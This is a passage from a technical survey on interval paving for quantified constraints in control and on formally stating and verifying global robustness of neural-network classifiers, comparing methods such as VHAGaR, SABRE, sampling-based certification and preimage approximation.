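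The outside test does the reverse, keeping midpoints for the disturbances and splitting the controls. It should succeed if, for some combination of disturbance midpoints, every piece of the controls fails. The paper's summary of the tests swaps "every" and "some" in this condition. Read literally, it would let the algorithm reject a box because a single piece of a control's range fails. The percentages reported for the cubic fit the correct version.

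The combined inside test uses the same fixed control values for every piece of the disturbance, so the control can no longer react to it. The cubic does not show this weakness because it has no ∃-variable apart from z. For the formula ∀w ∃u, x + u + w ∈ [-0.5, 0.5], with u and w in [-1, 1], the solution set is [-0.5, 0.5], and the plain inside test proves all of it in one step. With u fixed, however, the sum varies by 2 as w varies, while the goal is only 1 wide, so the combined test fails for every box. A simple remedy is to cut w first and choose a separate midpoint of u for each piece, which the quantifier order allows.

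### Results for the cubic

Goubault and colleagues used the same precision for x and p:

| Method | Undecided at 10⁻² | Undecided at 10⁻⁴ | Time at 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting of p | 7.0% | 6.0% | 0.16 s |
| Splitting one kind of variable per test | 4.3% | 3.0% | 233 s |
| Combined method with midpoints | 1.2% | 0.0% | 31 s |

The limits on c(x) explain these percentages, which are consistent with a search domain of width 5. Without splitting, x is undecided when c(x) lies in [-17/64, -13/64] or [11/64, 15/64], which covers 6.0% of the domain. The second method splits p only in the outside test. This moves that test's limits to the true ones, -16/64 and 12/64, but the inside test's limits stay at -13/64 and 11/64, so 3.0% of the domain remains undecided.

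That remainder was avoidable. The inside test has the prefix ∀x ∀p ∃z, so no ∃ comes before p and splitting p is exact. Goubault and colleagues note that the first block of ∀-variables can always be split, but their second method does not do this.

The second method is also the slowest. At precision 10⁻⁴, the algorithm cuts the undecided 3.0% of the domain into about 2,000 boxes, and the outside test tries about 4,000 pieces of p for each box without success. Goubault and colleagues suspect that this test wastes much of the running time. They add that derivatives take less computation to evaluate when half the variables are fixed.

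That many pieces aren't necessary. With the combined method and the precision for x still at 10⁻⁴, a precision of 0.1 for p gives only four pieces and leaves 0.9% undecided, and a precision of 0.01 leaves 0.1%.

### Requirements with only ∀

For the cubic, one can even do without splitting. Since p² increases on [0, 1/4], only the values p = 0 and p = 1/4 matter, and checking both gives the exact limits. Goldsztejn, Michel and Rueher (2008), in *An Efficient Algorithm for a Sharp Approximation of Universally Quantified Inequalities*, use this shortcut in a solver for requirements of the form ∀y, f(x, y) ≤ 0. Their example is

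∀y ∈ [0, 1], 10y - x - y² ≤ 0, with x in [0, 15],

whose solution set is [9, 15]. Their solver combines several steps:

- Fixing y at its midpoint, 0.5, shows that x must be at least 4.75, so everything below can go. Earlier solvers inserted the whole interval for y at this step and could not remove anything.
- For the remaining x, the inequality can fail only if x is at most 10 and y is at least 0.475. All x above 10 are therefore solutions, and the solver can ignore smaller values of y from then on.
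- Splitting y in half and using both midpoints raises the lower limit for x from 4.75 to 6.9375.
- The derivative 10 - 2y is positive, so only y = 1 matters. This gives x ≥ 9, the exact answer.

The first two steps use contractors, procedures that shrink a box without removing any point that satisfies a given condition. A contractor can remove a large part of a box at once, whereas the paving loop has to bisect the box and test again.

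Two collision problems from *Interval Constraint Solving for Camera Control and Motion Planning*, by Benhamou, Goualard and colleagues, allow a comparison with the 2026 method. The earlier paper's method handles a single ∀-variable, usually time. In the first problem, a point moves around a circle of radius 2.5, and the task is to find all positions in [-5, 5]² that are always at least 0.5 away from it. The exact answer is the whole square except the ring between radii 2 and 3. In the second, a robot arm with three segments moves for two units of time, and the task is to find all points in [0, 5]² that stay at least 0.5 away from its hand.

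For the robot arm at precision 0.1, Goubault and colleagues left 93% of the domain undecided without splitting and 52% when splitting one kind of variable. The combined method left 9.2% and was the only one to find a nonempty inner approximation. The hand moves far during the two units of time, so an inside test that treats the whole time interval at once cannot succeed. As with the cubic, the prefix contains only ∀-variables before z, so the second method could also have split the time in its inside test.

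| Problem and method | Undecided | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, combined method, precision 0.1 | 6.0% | 25 s |
| Circle, combined method, precision 0.01 | 0.4% | 3,100 s |
| Circle, Goldsztejn and colleagues | 0.1% | 32 s |
| Robot arm, combined method, precision 0.1 | 9.2% | 5.3 s |
| Robot arm, combined method, precision 0.01 | 0.8% | 291 s |
| Robot arm, Goldsztejn and colleagues | 0.1% | 4.1 s |

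The 2008 solver ran on a much older computer, yet it was about 70 to 100 times faster than the finer runs of the new method and left less undecided. Part of the difference is because the 2026 program is an unoptimized, interpreted prototype. The rest probably comes from contractors and monotonicity, which the new method does not use. For a requirement with only ∀ and an explicit formula, a specialized solver is the better choice, but it cannot handle a control that reacts to a disturbance.

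Some problems need no splitting. In one benchmark, x consists of two controller gains, v in [2, 10] and w in [40, 50], and the controlled system is stable when -5v² - 13v + vw - w is positive. Goubault and colleagues express this by requiring the expression to lie in the goal set [10⁻⁷, 100]. At precision 0.1, paving took 25 milliseconds and left 1.3% of the domain undecided. Paving took about as long when they replaced the coefficient 13 with an uncertain value between 12.5 and 13.5.

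### Quantified set inversion

Herrero, Sainz and colleagues (2005), in *Quantified Set Inversion Algorithm with Applications to Control*, had already combined the paving loop with quantifiers. They use modal intervals for the tests, which restricts them to prefixes with every ∀ before every ∃. One of their examples, written here as a square, is

∀x ∈ [0, 6] ∀z ∈ [6, 8] ∃y ∈ [2, 8], (x + y - 10)² - z = 0.

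In less than 0.05 seconds, their program showed that for every x and z, some y makes the left side at least 0.99 and another makes it at most about -2. By continuity, some y in between makes it exactly 0. The program cuts the ranges of x and z into pieces and tries fixed values of y separately for each piece, so y can still depend on x and z. The combined inside test of 2026 lacks this nesting.

Herrero and colleagues mainly apply their method to an F-16 aircraft. They look for the orientations relative to the airflow at which the control surfaces can balance the turning moments, whatever the exact values of the uncertain aerodynamic coefficients. With 28 such coefficients and two angles as free variables, the paving took 35 seconds at precision 0.1. The method requires each ∃-variable to appear in only one output. This holds here because the elevator alone controls the pitching moment, while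 the aileron and rudder control the rolling moment. The yawing moment also depends on the aileron and rudder, but Herrero and colleagues assume it is already under control. To include it, one would have to assign each control surface to one moment, as in the section on several outputs.

The older tests can be sharper where they apply. Goubault and colleagues apply modal intervals to the cubic by multiplying it out and treating the three occurrences of x as separate variables. The cubic c(x) is decreasing on [17/18, 19/18], so the result, [0.148, -0.067], is exact. (They print the first endpoint as 2.5002, which does not affect the conclusion.) This means that some z makes the expression at least 0.148 for all x and p, and another makes it at most -0.067. The slope bounds prove only margins of 0.073 and 0.042. However, the modal interval approach needs an explicit formula for f.

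The 2026 paper says earlier work is usually limited to one alternation. Ratschan's *Efficient Solving of Quantified Inequality Constraints over the Real Numbers* is an exception. It treats general quantified formulas built from inequalities, with a bounded range for every variable. The solver removes parts of these ranges that cannot contain solutions, then does the same for the negated formula to find parts that contain only solutions. A condition f(x, p) ∈ G with a box G is a set of inequalities, so the solver could already handle more than one alternation when f is given by an explicit formula. The 2026 method works from bounds on derivatives, so f may also be a flow, and its test lets a control cancel a disturbance without splitting.

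### Growth with the number of variables

The number of free variables is the main limit on paving. If the solution set is a cube with side 1 and the precision is 0.01, covering its boundary takes about 400 boxes in two dimensions, 60,000 in three and more than 10¹¹ in six. Jaulin and Walter found that the computing time grows exponentially with the dimension, and considered paving realistic for problems with fewer than about ten parameters. Memory is less of a problem, because the list of untested boxes stays short and the labelled boxes can go to disk.

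Quantified variables require much less computation than free variables as long as the algorithm doesn't split them, since each adds only one term to the bounds. Once the algorithm splits them, they require as much computation as free variables. Cutting six parameters into ten pieces each gives a million combinations for every box X. In the circle problem, making the precision ten times finer requires about ten times as many boxes along the boundary and ten times as many time intervals, and the running time rose by a factor of 124.

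Contractors reduce the number of boxes but do not stop it from growing. Another problem from Benhamou and colleagues is to find three angles describing an orbit that always keeps a new satellite away from three others. Goldsztejn and colleagues needed 227 seconds to decide 60% of its domain.

Other work tries to bisect fewer variables. Jaulin uses interval constraint propagation, which passes the limits on one variable through the equations to tighten the limits on the others. Desrochers and Jaulin, in *Chain of set inversion problems; Application to reachability analysis*, use symbolic methods to rewrite a problem as a chain of simpler set inversions. For a large class of problems, including finding the initial states from which an uncertain discrete-time system reaches a target, this gives an accurate result without bisecting the parameters.

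## Stating robustness of a neural network over its whole input domain

Local robustness, as defined in the first section, concerns one reference input and its neighbourhood, so proving it for every test image gives no guarantee for new images. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) therefore studies global specifications, which also cover inputs far from any known input. Such a specification quantifies over both the input x and the perturbation δ, and the order of the quantifiers matters, as it did for controls and disturbances.

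### What each prefix says

The classifier from the first section scores class A by max(0, x) and class B by 0.5. If ties go to B, it predicts A for x above 0.5 and B otherwise. Let x range over [0, 1] and δ over [-ε, ε], where x + δ may fall outside [0, 1]. "Same class" means that x and x + δ get the same prediction.

| Statement | Meaning | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∀x ∀δ, same class | Every input is robust | False | False |
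| x free, ∀δ, same class | The set of robust inputs | [0, 0.1] and (0.9, 1] | Empty |
| ∃x ∀δ, same class | Some input is robust | True | False |
| ∀x ∃δ, different class | Every input has an attack | False | True |
| ∃δ ∀x, different class | One perturbation changes every prediction | False | False |
| ∃δ ∀x, class A | One perturbation forces class A everywhere | False | True |

The claim "some input is robust" is weak, since a local robustness proof for one input establishes it. It is false exactly when every input has an attack.

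At ε = 0.6 every input has an attack, but no single perturbation changes every prediction. An attack needs a positive δ for inputs up to 0.5 and a negative δ for inputs above 0.5, just as y had to depend on x in ∀x ∃y, x + y = 0. However, δ = 0.6 moves every input above 0.5, so the network assigns class A to every input, including those already in class A. A perturbation that changes every prediction and a trigger that forces a chosen class therefore need separate formulas.

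Practical triggers rarely work on every input. A trigger that succeeds on 99% of inputs does not satisfy ∃δ ∀x, so proving that no universal trigger exists does not rule out such a trigger. Wurm describes a procedure by Pham and Sun that instead certifies that no trigger of a given shape reaches a given success rate.

### The decision-boundary objection

The statement ∀x ∀δ fails for every positive ε in the example, and for any classifier that predicts two classes on a connected domain. If we move from an input in one class to an input in the other in steps shorter than ε, the prediction must change at some step, and the input just before that step is not robust. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, conclude that no non-trivial classifier is robust at every input. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness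 Certification*, note that such robustness would force the classifier's predictions to be constant.

One could weaken the requirement by accepting either label near the boundary. According to *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024), this would require a strip of width ε between the classes in which both labels are allowed, and the usual training methods do not produce such strips.

The objection applies to classes, which jump at the boundary, but not to the scores, which change continuously. In the example, neither score changes by more than ε, even at x = 0.5. MathWorks separates "stability", which limits the change in the outputs, from "robustness", which concerns the class. Stability is enough for a network that outputs a steering angle, but it does not determine whether a classifier's label can change.

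For classification, one option is to require robustness only where the network is confident. In the example, A's score exceeds B's by more than 0.4 only when x is above 0.9, and all of those inputs are robust at ε = 0.4.

Another reply is to restrict the domain, for instance to the conditions the designers built the network for. This works only if the restriction removes the boundary, because the walking argument applies to any connected domain with two classes. The argument fails on a domain made of separate pieces, such as [0, 0.1] and [0.95, 1], because no short step crosses the gap. For images, however, the pieces are hard to locate. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that there is generally no formal description of the meaningful inputs.

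One can also leave x free and compute the set of robust inputs. The objection then means only that this set is not the whole domain. In the example, the set excludes the inputs between 0.1 and 0.9, and the width of this gap is more informative than a plain "false". A confidence threshold gives an inner approximation of the set, since every input above the threshold is robust. The approximation can be poor, because a single vulnerable input with high confidence raises the threshold for all the others.

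### Exists-forall-exists with an output tolerance

For real-valued outputs, we can use the space tolerance from control. Let the error e be at most τ in size in every output. The pattern then defines two sets:

- The robust reachable set {z | ∃x ∀δ ∃e, z = N(x + δ) + e} contains the reference values that some input keeps within τ under every perturbation.
- The robust input set {x | ∃z ∀δ ∃e, z = N(x + δ) + e} contains the inputs for which such a reference value exists.

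Goubault and Putot use the output version for control systems, with the control and the initial state in place of x. No published work seems to use the pattern to define global robustness for neural networks. The verification studies discussed below use only ∀, or replace ∀x with a probability. Wurm's common form for network properties, which also covers previously studied properties, has only two quantifiers. The method of Goubault and colleagues applies to the input version, but their examples come from control and geometry.

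The pattern may be rare because most of its alternations are unnecessary. An error e of size at most τ with z = N(x + δ) + e exists exactly when |N(x + δ) - z| ≤ τ in every output. The robust reachable set is therefore

{z | ∃x ∀δ, |N(x + δ) - z| ≤ τ},

which has one alternation instead of two.

In the robust input set, we can remove ∃z as well. Fix x, and suppose that output j ranges from mj to Mj as δ varies. Some value zj lies within τ of this whole range exactly when Mj - mj ≤ 2τ, and the midpoint is then such a value. Each output has its own tolerance, so the midpoints together form a valid z. The set becomes

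{x | ∀δ ∀δ′, |N(x + δ) - N(x + δ′)| ≤ 2τ},

with no alternation left.

The last step needs a box tolerance. Suppose instead that e can be any vector of Euclidean length at most τ, and that the perturbed outputs fill an equilateral triangle with side 2τ. Any two outputs are at most 2τ apart, so every pair passes the test. But the triangle's centre is about 1.15τ from each corner, and every other point is further than that from at least one corner, so no z is within τ of all the outputs.

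If every input in a box Ω must belong to the robust input set, the full prefix is ∀x ∃z ∀δ ∃e. This too reduces to a statement with only ∀, provided that perturbed inputs have to stay in Ω:

Any two inputs in Ω that differ by at most 2ε in each coordinate have outputs that differ by at most 2τ.

Two perturbed versions of x differ by at most 2ε in each coordinate. Conversely, two inputs that differ by at most 2ε in each coordinate are both perturbed versions of their midpoint. A verifier that compares pairs of inputs can therefore check the longer statement if we double both tolerances. The order of ∃z and ∀x still matters, because with ∃z in front, all inputs share one reference value and the outputs can vary by at most 2τ over the whole domain.

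### A free reference or the clean output

Published definitions usually fix the reference z at the clean output N(x), which gives the set {x | ∀δ, |N(x + δ) - N(x)| ≤ τ}. *CheckINN* (2022), which describes network verification in the theorem prover Imandra, lists this version as "standard robustness". This set lies inside the set with a free reference, since N(x) is one possible choice of z. Conversely, an input that is robust with a free reference and tolerance τ is robust with the clean output and tolerance 2τ.

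The single neuron N(x) = max(0, x) shows the difference. Here x ranges over [-1, 1] and ε = 0.4.

| τ | Robust reachable set | Robust inputs, free z | Robust inputs, z = N(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0} | [-1, -0.4] | [-1, -0.4] |
| 0.2 | [-0.2, 0.2] | [-1, 0] | [-1, -0.2] |
| 0.3 | [-0.3, 0.3] | [-1, 0.2] | [-1, -0.1] |
| 0.4 | [-0.4, 1] | [-1, 1] | [-1, 1] |

At x = 0.2, the perturbed outputs range from 0 to 0.6. With τ = 0.3, the reference z = 0.3 is within τ of all of them, but the clean output N(x) = 0.2 is not, because it is 0.4 away from 0.6. A free reference is appropriate if the output only has to stay within a window of width 2τ. If another component already relies on the clean output, the reference should be N(x).

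Without a tolerance, the robust reachable set is {0}. For control systems, requiring exact equality after an unmeasured disturbance almost always gave an empty set. Here the set contains 0 because a ReLU neuron outputs 0 for every negative input, so it can cancel a perturbation completely.

### Finding the smallest confidence threshold

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen treat the confidence threshold κ as the unknown. They define the confidence in a class c as its score minus the highest score of any other class. For a given class and type of perturbation, they look for the smallest κ such that

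∀x ∀δ, if the confidence in c at x is at least κ, then x + δ also gets class c.

The tool VHAGaR encodes two copies of the network, one for x and one for x + δ, as a mixed-integer program. This is an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver searches for the most confident input that has a successful attack. Each attack it finds gives a lower bound on κ, and proving that no vulnerable input exceeds a certain confidence gives an upper bound. To speed up the search, VHAGaR adds known relations between neurons in the two copies and starts from attacks that optimize the input and the perturbation together.

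In the tests, the networks had between 20 and 2,077 neurons and classified small images from the MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets. With a three-hour time limit, the average gap between the bounds was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for the verifier Marabou.

An MNIST network with 100 neurons provides an example of such a threshold. Each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.1. The results are averages over the classes, given as percentages of the highest confidence any input can reach.

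| Method | Lower bound on κ | Upper bound on κ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VHAGaR | 80% | 81% | 0.4 min |
| Marabou | 54% | 154% | 180 min |
| Attacks on 70,000 dataset images | 42% | None | 0.1 min |
| Attacks on 70,000 random inputs | 6% | None | 0.2 min |

Marabou's upper bound exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee. The attacks on dataset images found no vulnerable input with a confidence above 42%, although there are vulnerable inputs with confidence up to about 80%.

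VHAGaR's threshold is almost exact, but here the guarantee typically covers no images in the dataset, because their highest confidence is only 73% on average. If pixels can change by only 0.05, the threshold falls to 57–58% and the guarantee covers the most confident images. For rotations by 10 degrees on a network with 550 neurons, the threshold is about 80%, but images in the dataset reach a confidence of only 30%. The usefulness of a threshold therefore depends on the confidence of realistic inputs.

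### Comparing pairs of inputs

Fukuda and colleagues verify a tolerance on the outputs instead of the class. For a box Ω of inputs, their definition of global robustness is

A neural network N is robust over its whole input domain Ω if, for all inputs y and ŷ in Ω that differ by at most ε in every coordinate, a chosen output satisfies |N(y) - N(ŷ)| ≤ τ.

This condition means that all of Ω is robust when the clean output is the reference. With both tolerances doubled, it is the reduced form of ∀x ∃z ∀δ ∃e for that output.

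Their tool SABRE bounds the difference between the two copies of the network at every neuron. Suppose a ReLU's inputs in the two copies differ by Δ, with Δ between -1 and 1. Its outputs then differ by between 0 and Δ. An earlier verifier, RaVeN, encloses this region between two straight lines, which allows an output difference of up to 0.5 in either direction even at Δ = 0, where the true difference is 0. SABRE removes this error by treating Δ ≥ 0 and Δ ≤ 0 as separate problems, in each of which linear constraints describe the region exactly. It keeps splitting neurons this way until it has proved every subproblem, finds a real counterexample or runs out of time. The method is incomplete because SABRE still approximates the individual ReLUs after fixing the sign of a difference.

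Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems, with networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons and time limits from 7 minutes to two hours. RaVeN alone solved 115 problems and SABRE solved another 204, leaving 498 unsolved. Splitting individual ReLUs, as verifiers for local robustness do, solved only 93 or 98 beyond RaVeN, depending on the rule for choosing the next neuron. But ReLU splitting did better than SABRE on the CIFAR-10 network, especially for the smallest ε. Fukuda and colleagues attribute this to the many neurons in that network that may be either active or inactive.

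For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the domain Ω for "global" robustness is a box around one seed image in which each pixel can change by at most 12/256 of its range, so each proof covers all pairs of similar images only within a small neighbourhood. Only the benchmark ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, takes its domain from the system's operating ranges. SABRE and RaVeN together solved 109 of its 230 problems.

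### Certification by sampling

Blohm and colleagues replace "for every input" with "for most inputs". They measure an input's confidence with softmax, which turns the scores into numbers that add up to 1, and its robustness by the distance to the nearest input with a different class. They bound the probability that an input with confidence of at least κ has robustness below ρ.

The method draws random inputs and plots each one's confidence against its robustness. The counterexamples for a given κ and ρ fill a corner region of this plot. With high probability, a large enough sample contains a point from every corner region that has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. If a region contains no sampled point, its probability is therefore below this threshold. Dividing the threshold by the share of inputs with confidence of at least κ, which must be at least 1%, gives a failure rate below 1%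 among these inputs. The statement holds for all pairs κ and ρ at once with a probability of 99%.

This takes 989,534 samples, regardless of the number of pixels, classes or weights, because the corner regions always lie in a plane. Blohm and colleagues could thus test networks with 39,000 to 9.5 million parameters. A run on the largest network took about 39 minutes when it had standard training and five hours when it was trained against attacks. In 211 of 230 runs, the results on unseen test images agreed with the guarantee. In the worst run, 1.7% of the test images above some confidence level were less robust than promised, while the guarantee allows at most 1%.

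The guarantee depends on the method used to measure robustness at each sample. For the largest networks, Blohm and colleagues used a gradient-based attack, which may miss the nearest counterexample. The result limits how often this attack succeeds within a given distance, but another attack might succeed more often. For two MNIST networks, they also used a verifier that proves a lower bound on robustness at each sample. This experiment used 31,635 samples and a weaker failure limit of 5%.

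The samples must also come from the same distribution as the inputs the network will receive in use. Blohm and colleagues approximated this distribution by adding random noise to validation images, and they proved how the guarantee weakens if the two distributions differ. Let Λ be the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. The 1% limit then becomes (0.0001 + Λ)/(0.01 - Λ), which is about 12% for Λ = 0.001. For Λ = 0.005 it exceeds 100%, so the guarantee is empty.

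## Enclosing the robust inputs of a neural network

The paving algorithm uses slope bounds to label boxes of inputs, so it can enclose the robust inputs of a neural network if we can bound the network's slopes. Goubault and colleagues state the underlying theorem for continuously differentiable functions. A ReLU network's slope jumps at its kinks, but the method still works if we keep track of the slope's sign.

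### Slopes, layer by layer

For a ReLU network and a box of inputs, we can bound the slopes in three steps:

1. Use interval arithmetic to find an interval [l, u] that contains the input of each neuron.
2. Give the neuron the slope 1 if l ≥ 0, the slope 0 if u ≤ 0, and the slope interval [0, 1] if its sign is undecided.
3. Multiply the weight matrices and these slopes in the order of the layers, again with interval arithmetic.

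*Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) encloses slopes in this way. The weights are fixed, so all the uncertainty comes from neurons with an undecided sign. If every neuron's sign is decided, the network is affine on the whole box and the slopes are exact.

Take the network

N(x) = ReLU(2x) - ReLU(2x - 2).

The network outputs 0 for x ≤ 0, 2x for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and 2 for x ≥ 1. If the two neurons have slopes s1 and s2, the network has slope 2s1 - 2s2. On [0.8, 1.2], the first neuron is active and the second may be active or inactive, so interval arithmetic bounds the network's slope by [0, 2]. On [-1, 2], both neurons may be active or inactive, and the bound becomes [-2, 2], although the network never decreases. The bound includes negative slopes because interval arithmetic treats s1 and s2 as independent, whereas the second neuron can only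 be active if the first one is.

*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) obtains tighter results by replacing the intervals in step 3 with linear bounds. Exact results are harder to get because, according to *RecurJac* (2018), finding the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient is equivalent to the NP-complete problem Max-Cut even for networks with one hidden layer.

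### Why the kinks do no harm

The proof uses differences instead of derivatives. If a and b are two possible inputs of a neuron, then

ReLU(a) - ReLU(b) = s(a - b)

for some s in the neuron's slope interval. For a = 1 and b = -1, for example, s is 1/2. The weights multiply such differences and the constant vectors cancel. For any two points y and y′ of the box, N(y) - N(y′) is therefore the sum of the terms Jj(yj - y′j), where each Jj lies in the slope interval [pj, qj] computed for input j. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, also define slope bounds by such quotients, and note that bounds based only on Lipschitz continuity apply to ReLU networks.

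If input j moves by at most r from its reference value, the output changes by at most r times the larger of |pj| and |qj|. If pj is positive, the change takes every value from -pj·r to pj·r, by the continuity argument in the first section. If qj is negative, the same holds with |qj| in place of pj. If [pj, qj] contains 0, only a change of 0 is guaranteed.

For a ReLU network, a lower bound on the absolute value of the slope is not enough to compute an inner approximation of the range. For example, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x) has a slope of absolute value 1 everywhere except at 0. With L = 1, the formula for differentiable functions would give the inner approximation [-1, 1] on [-1, 1], but the true range is [0, 1]. The formula fails because it requires a continuous derivative, and the slope of |x| jumps from -1 to 1 at 0. The three steps avoid this error because they give the slope interval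 [-1, 1], which contains 0, so L = 0.

The error can arise in methods that go through the affine pieces one at a time. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) writes the slopes of each piece as a product of the weight matrices, with a zero or one for each neuron. An inner approximation that uses these slopes must merge them into one interval per input before taking absolute values.

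### The exact sets for the example

Let x range over [-1, 2] and the perturbation δ over [-0.1, 0.1], where x + δ may leave the domain. We can find all the sets by hand using the definitions from the previous section.

| τ | Robust reachable set | Robust inputs, free z | Robust inputs, z = N(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | [-0.3, 2.3] | [-1, 2] | [-1, 2] |
| 0.1 | [-0.1, 0.1] and [1.9, 2.1] | [-1, 0] and [1, 2] | [-1, -0.05] and [1.05, 2] |

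On the ramp, the perturbation moves the output by up to 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 in each direction. This is within a tolerance of 0.3 but exceeds 0.1, so for τ = 0.1 none of the sets contains the middle of the ramp. As with the single neuron in the previous section, fixing the reference at N(x) also excludes some inputs near the kinks, such as x = 0.

### Testing three boxes

For τ = 0.1 and a free reference, we write the requirement as

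∃z ∈ [0, 2] ∀δ, N(x + δ) - z ∈ [-0.1, 0.1].

The tests add ∃e for a value e in the goal set [-0.1, 0.1] and look at N(x + δ) - z - e.

| Box for x | Slope of N | Inside test | Outside test | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [-1, -0.2] | 0 | [-2.1, 0.1] | Not needed | Inside |
| [0.2, 0.4] | 2 | Empty | Empty | Outside |
| [-0.1, 0.1] | Between 0 and 2 | Empty | [-2.3, 0.3] | Undecided |

For the first box, the value at the centre is 0 - 1 = -1. The quantifier ∃e adds a radius of 0.1, ∀δ subtracts nothing because the network is flat there, and ∃z adds 1. The result contains 0, so the box is inside. For the second box, ∀δ would have to subtract 0.2 from a radius of 0.1, which leaves nothing. This also holds in the outer approximation, so the whole box is outside. For the third box, the inside test must use a slope of 2 and the outside test a slope of 0, so neither succeeds.

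With d inputs, each perturbed by up to ε, the inside test comes down to the condition

ε(U1 + ... + Ud) ≤ τ,

where Uj bounds the size of the slope in input j, provided that the interval for z is wide enough. The box for x can be large, because z may follow x. The outside test is harder to satisfy in a large network. It needs slopes that are provably different from 0, and a few undecided neurons can be enough to put 0 into every slope interval.

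### Splitting the perturbation

Making the boxes for x smaller doesn't settle the third case. If x is within 0.1 of a kink, x + δ reaches both sides of the kink however small the box is. The undecided region therefore stays near (-0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 1.1), which together make up 13% of the domain, although the true boundary is only the two points 0 and 1.

Splitting δ can help, but not if the formula treats the tolerance e as a parameter in the exact equation N(x + δ) + e = z. The combined inside test fixes every ∃-parameter at the midpoint of a piece, including z and e, so N(x + δ) must have the same value for every δ. This is false for every x between -0.1 and 0, so these inputs stay undecided at any precision. Even where the network is flat, z - e must equal its output exactly, so a rounding error is enough to make the test fail.

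If the tolerance is in the goal set, e can depend on δ in the test. For example, we can test the box [-0.05, -0.03] by fixing z = 0.05 and cutting δ into eight pieces. For the piece [0.025, 0.05], x + δ crosses the kink. The value at the centre is -0.05, and the slopes reduce the tolerance of 0.1 by at most 2 × (0.01 + 0.0125) = 0.045. The resulting interval [-0.105, 0.005] contains 0, so this piece passes. The other seven also pass, so the box is inside the robust set.

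The combined outside test still fails on the other side of 0. It fixes δ and lets z vary, so z can always match the one output that remains. The reduced form from the previous section avoids this problem:

∀δ ∀δ′, N(x + δ) - N(x + δ′) ∈ [-0.2, 0.2].

The reduced form has no z left to adapt. The outside test may use any fixed perturbations, so we choose δ = 0.1 and δ′ = -0.1. For x between 0 and 0.1, the difference is then 2x + 0.2, which exceeds 0.2 for every positive x. The inside test may split both δ and δ′ because both are universally quantified, and four pieces of each are enough to prove that [-0.05, -0.03] is inside. The undecided region now shrinks towards the two boundary points. But the reduced form has two perturbations per input, so ten inputs with four pieces per perturbation would require 4²⁰, or about 10¹², combinations for each box.

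Bounding the outputs directly can also reduce splitting. For a single x close to 0, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of N(x + δ). For x above 1.1, it gives [1.6, 2.4] even though the output is always 2, whereas the slope bound of 0 is exact. Methods for larger networks usually combine the strengths of both approaches by bounding the output between two linear functions of the input.

### Preimages

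The preimage of a set Y under a network f is the set of all inputs x with f(x) in Y. It is a robust input set with no quantified parameters. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) recalls that computing it exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The paper uses approximate preimages during training to find whole regions where a learned safety certificate fails, whereas an ordinary attack finds single points.

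*PREMAP* (2024) approximates preimages of ReLU networks by unions of polytopes. It bounds the network by linear functions, and if the result is too loose, it splits the inputs or fixes the sign of a ReLU neuron. In one test on images of handwritten digits, all pixels in a patch could change, and the goal was an outer approximation at most 1.25 times as large as the preimage. For two of the patches, with 10 × 10 and 16 × 15 pixels, the whole input region already met this goal, so the experiment used stricter limits of 1.1 and 1.05. The second patch has 240 free inputs, but it is an easy case because the preimage nearly fills its domain. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) extends the method to convolutional networks and adds confidence intervals for the volumes.

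The polytopes are proven to lie inside the preimage, but no theorem bounds in advance how much of it they will cover. The tools estimate this coverage by sampling while they run, and *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) identifies this step as an obstacle to scaling. Its own method relaxes the guarantee of containment, so the returned set may include inputs outside the preimage. With a chosen confidence, these inputs make up at most a fraction ε of the set's volume, and the set covers a required share of the preimage.

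We can use preimages for robustness by treating the perturbation δ as an additional input. Consider all pairs (x, δ) for which N(x + δ) differs from the reference N(x) by more than τ. Projecting an outer approximation of this set onto x gives a set that contains every non-robust input, so all inputs outside it are certified robust. Projecting an inner approximation gives inputs that are certainly not robust. This method doubles the number of inputs and covers a single block of ∀. Each further alternation would require another complement and another projection, and these operations quickly become complicated for unions of polytopes.

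One way to find an inner set with less computation is to guess one and check it. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) does this for systems with a neural network in the control loop, to find states that are certain to reach a target. Its first method, SHARP, shrinks an outer box around the box's centre until a forward computation proves that all trajectories from it reach the target. The second, CRISP, fits a box to sampled states that reach the target, which needs fewer forward computations and allows a different centre.

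Fixing the centre of the box can leave out robust inputs. In the example network, the left piece of the robust inputs is [-1, 0]. If its outer approximation is [-1, 0.1], shrinking that box around its centre, -0.45, gives at best [-0.9, 0], but a box with a free centre can cover the whole piece.

### Networks with Bernstein activations

Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, make the network easier to bound by using activation functions that are polynomials in Bernstein form, which are weighted sums of fixed basis polynomials on an interval. The smallest and largest weights bound the polynomial on that interval. For x² on [-1, 1], the weights are 1, -1 and 1, so the bounds are [-1, 1]. On [0, 1], the weights are 0, 0 and 1, and the bounds [0, 1] are exact.

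The method encloses all inputs in a box that lead to outputs in a target set. It works on patterns, each consisting of an input box and an interval for every neuron, and repeats these steps:

1. Bound each activation between two parallel lines and combine them into linear functions L(x) and U(x) with L(x) ≤ output ≤ U(x).
2. Work backward from the target to cut off parts of the pattern that cannot reach it.
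3. If the target is "output ≤ h", add the inputs with U(x) ≤ h to the inner set and discard those with L(x) > h.
4. Split the pattern if inputs remain undecided.

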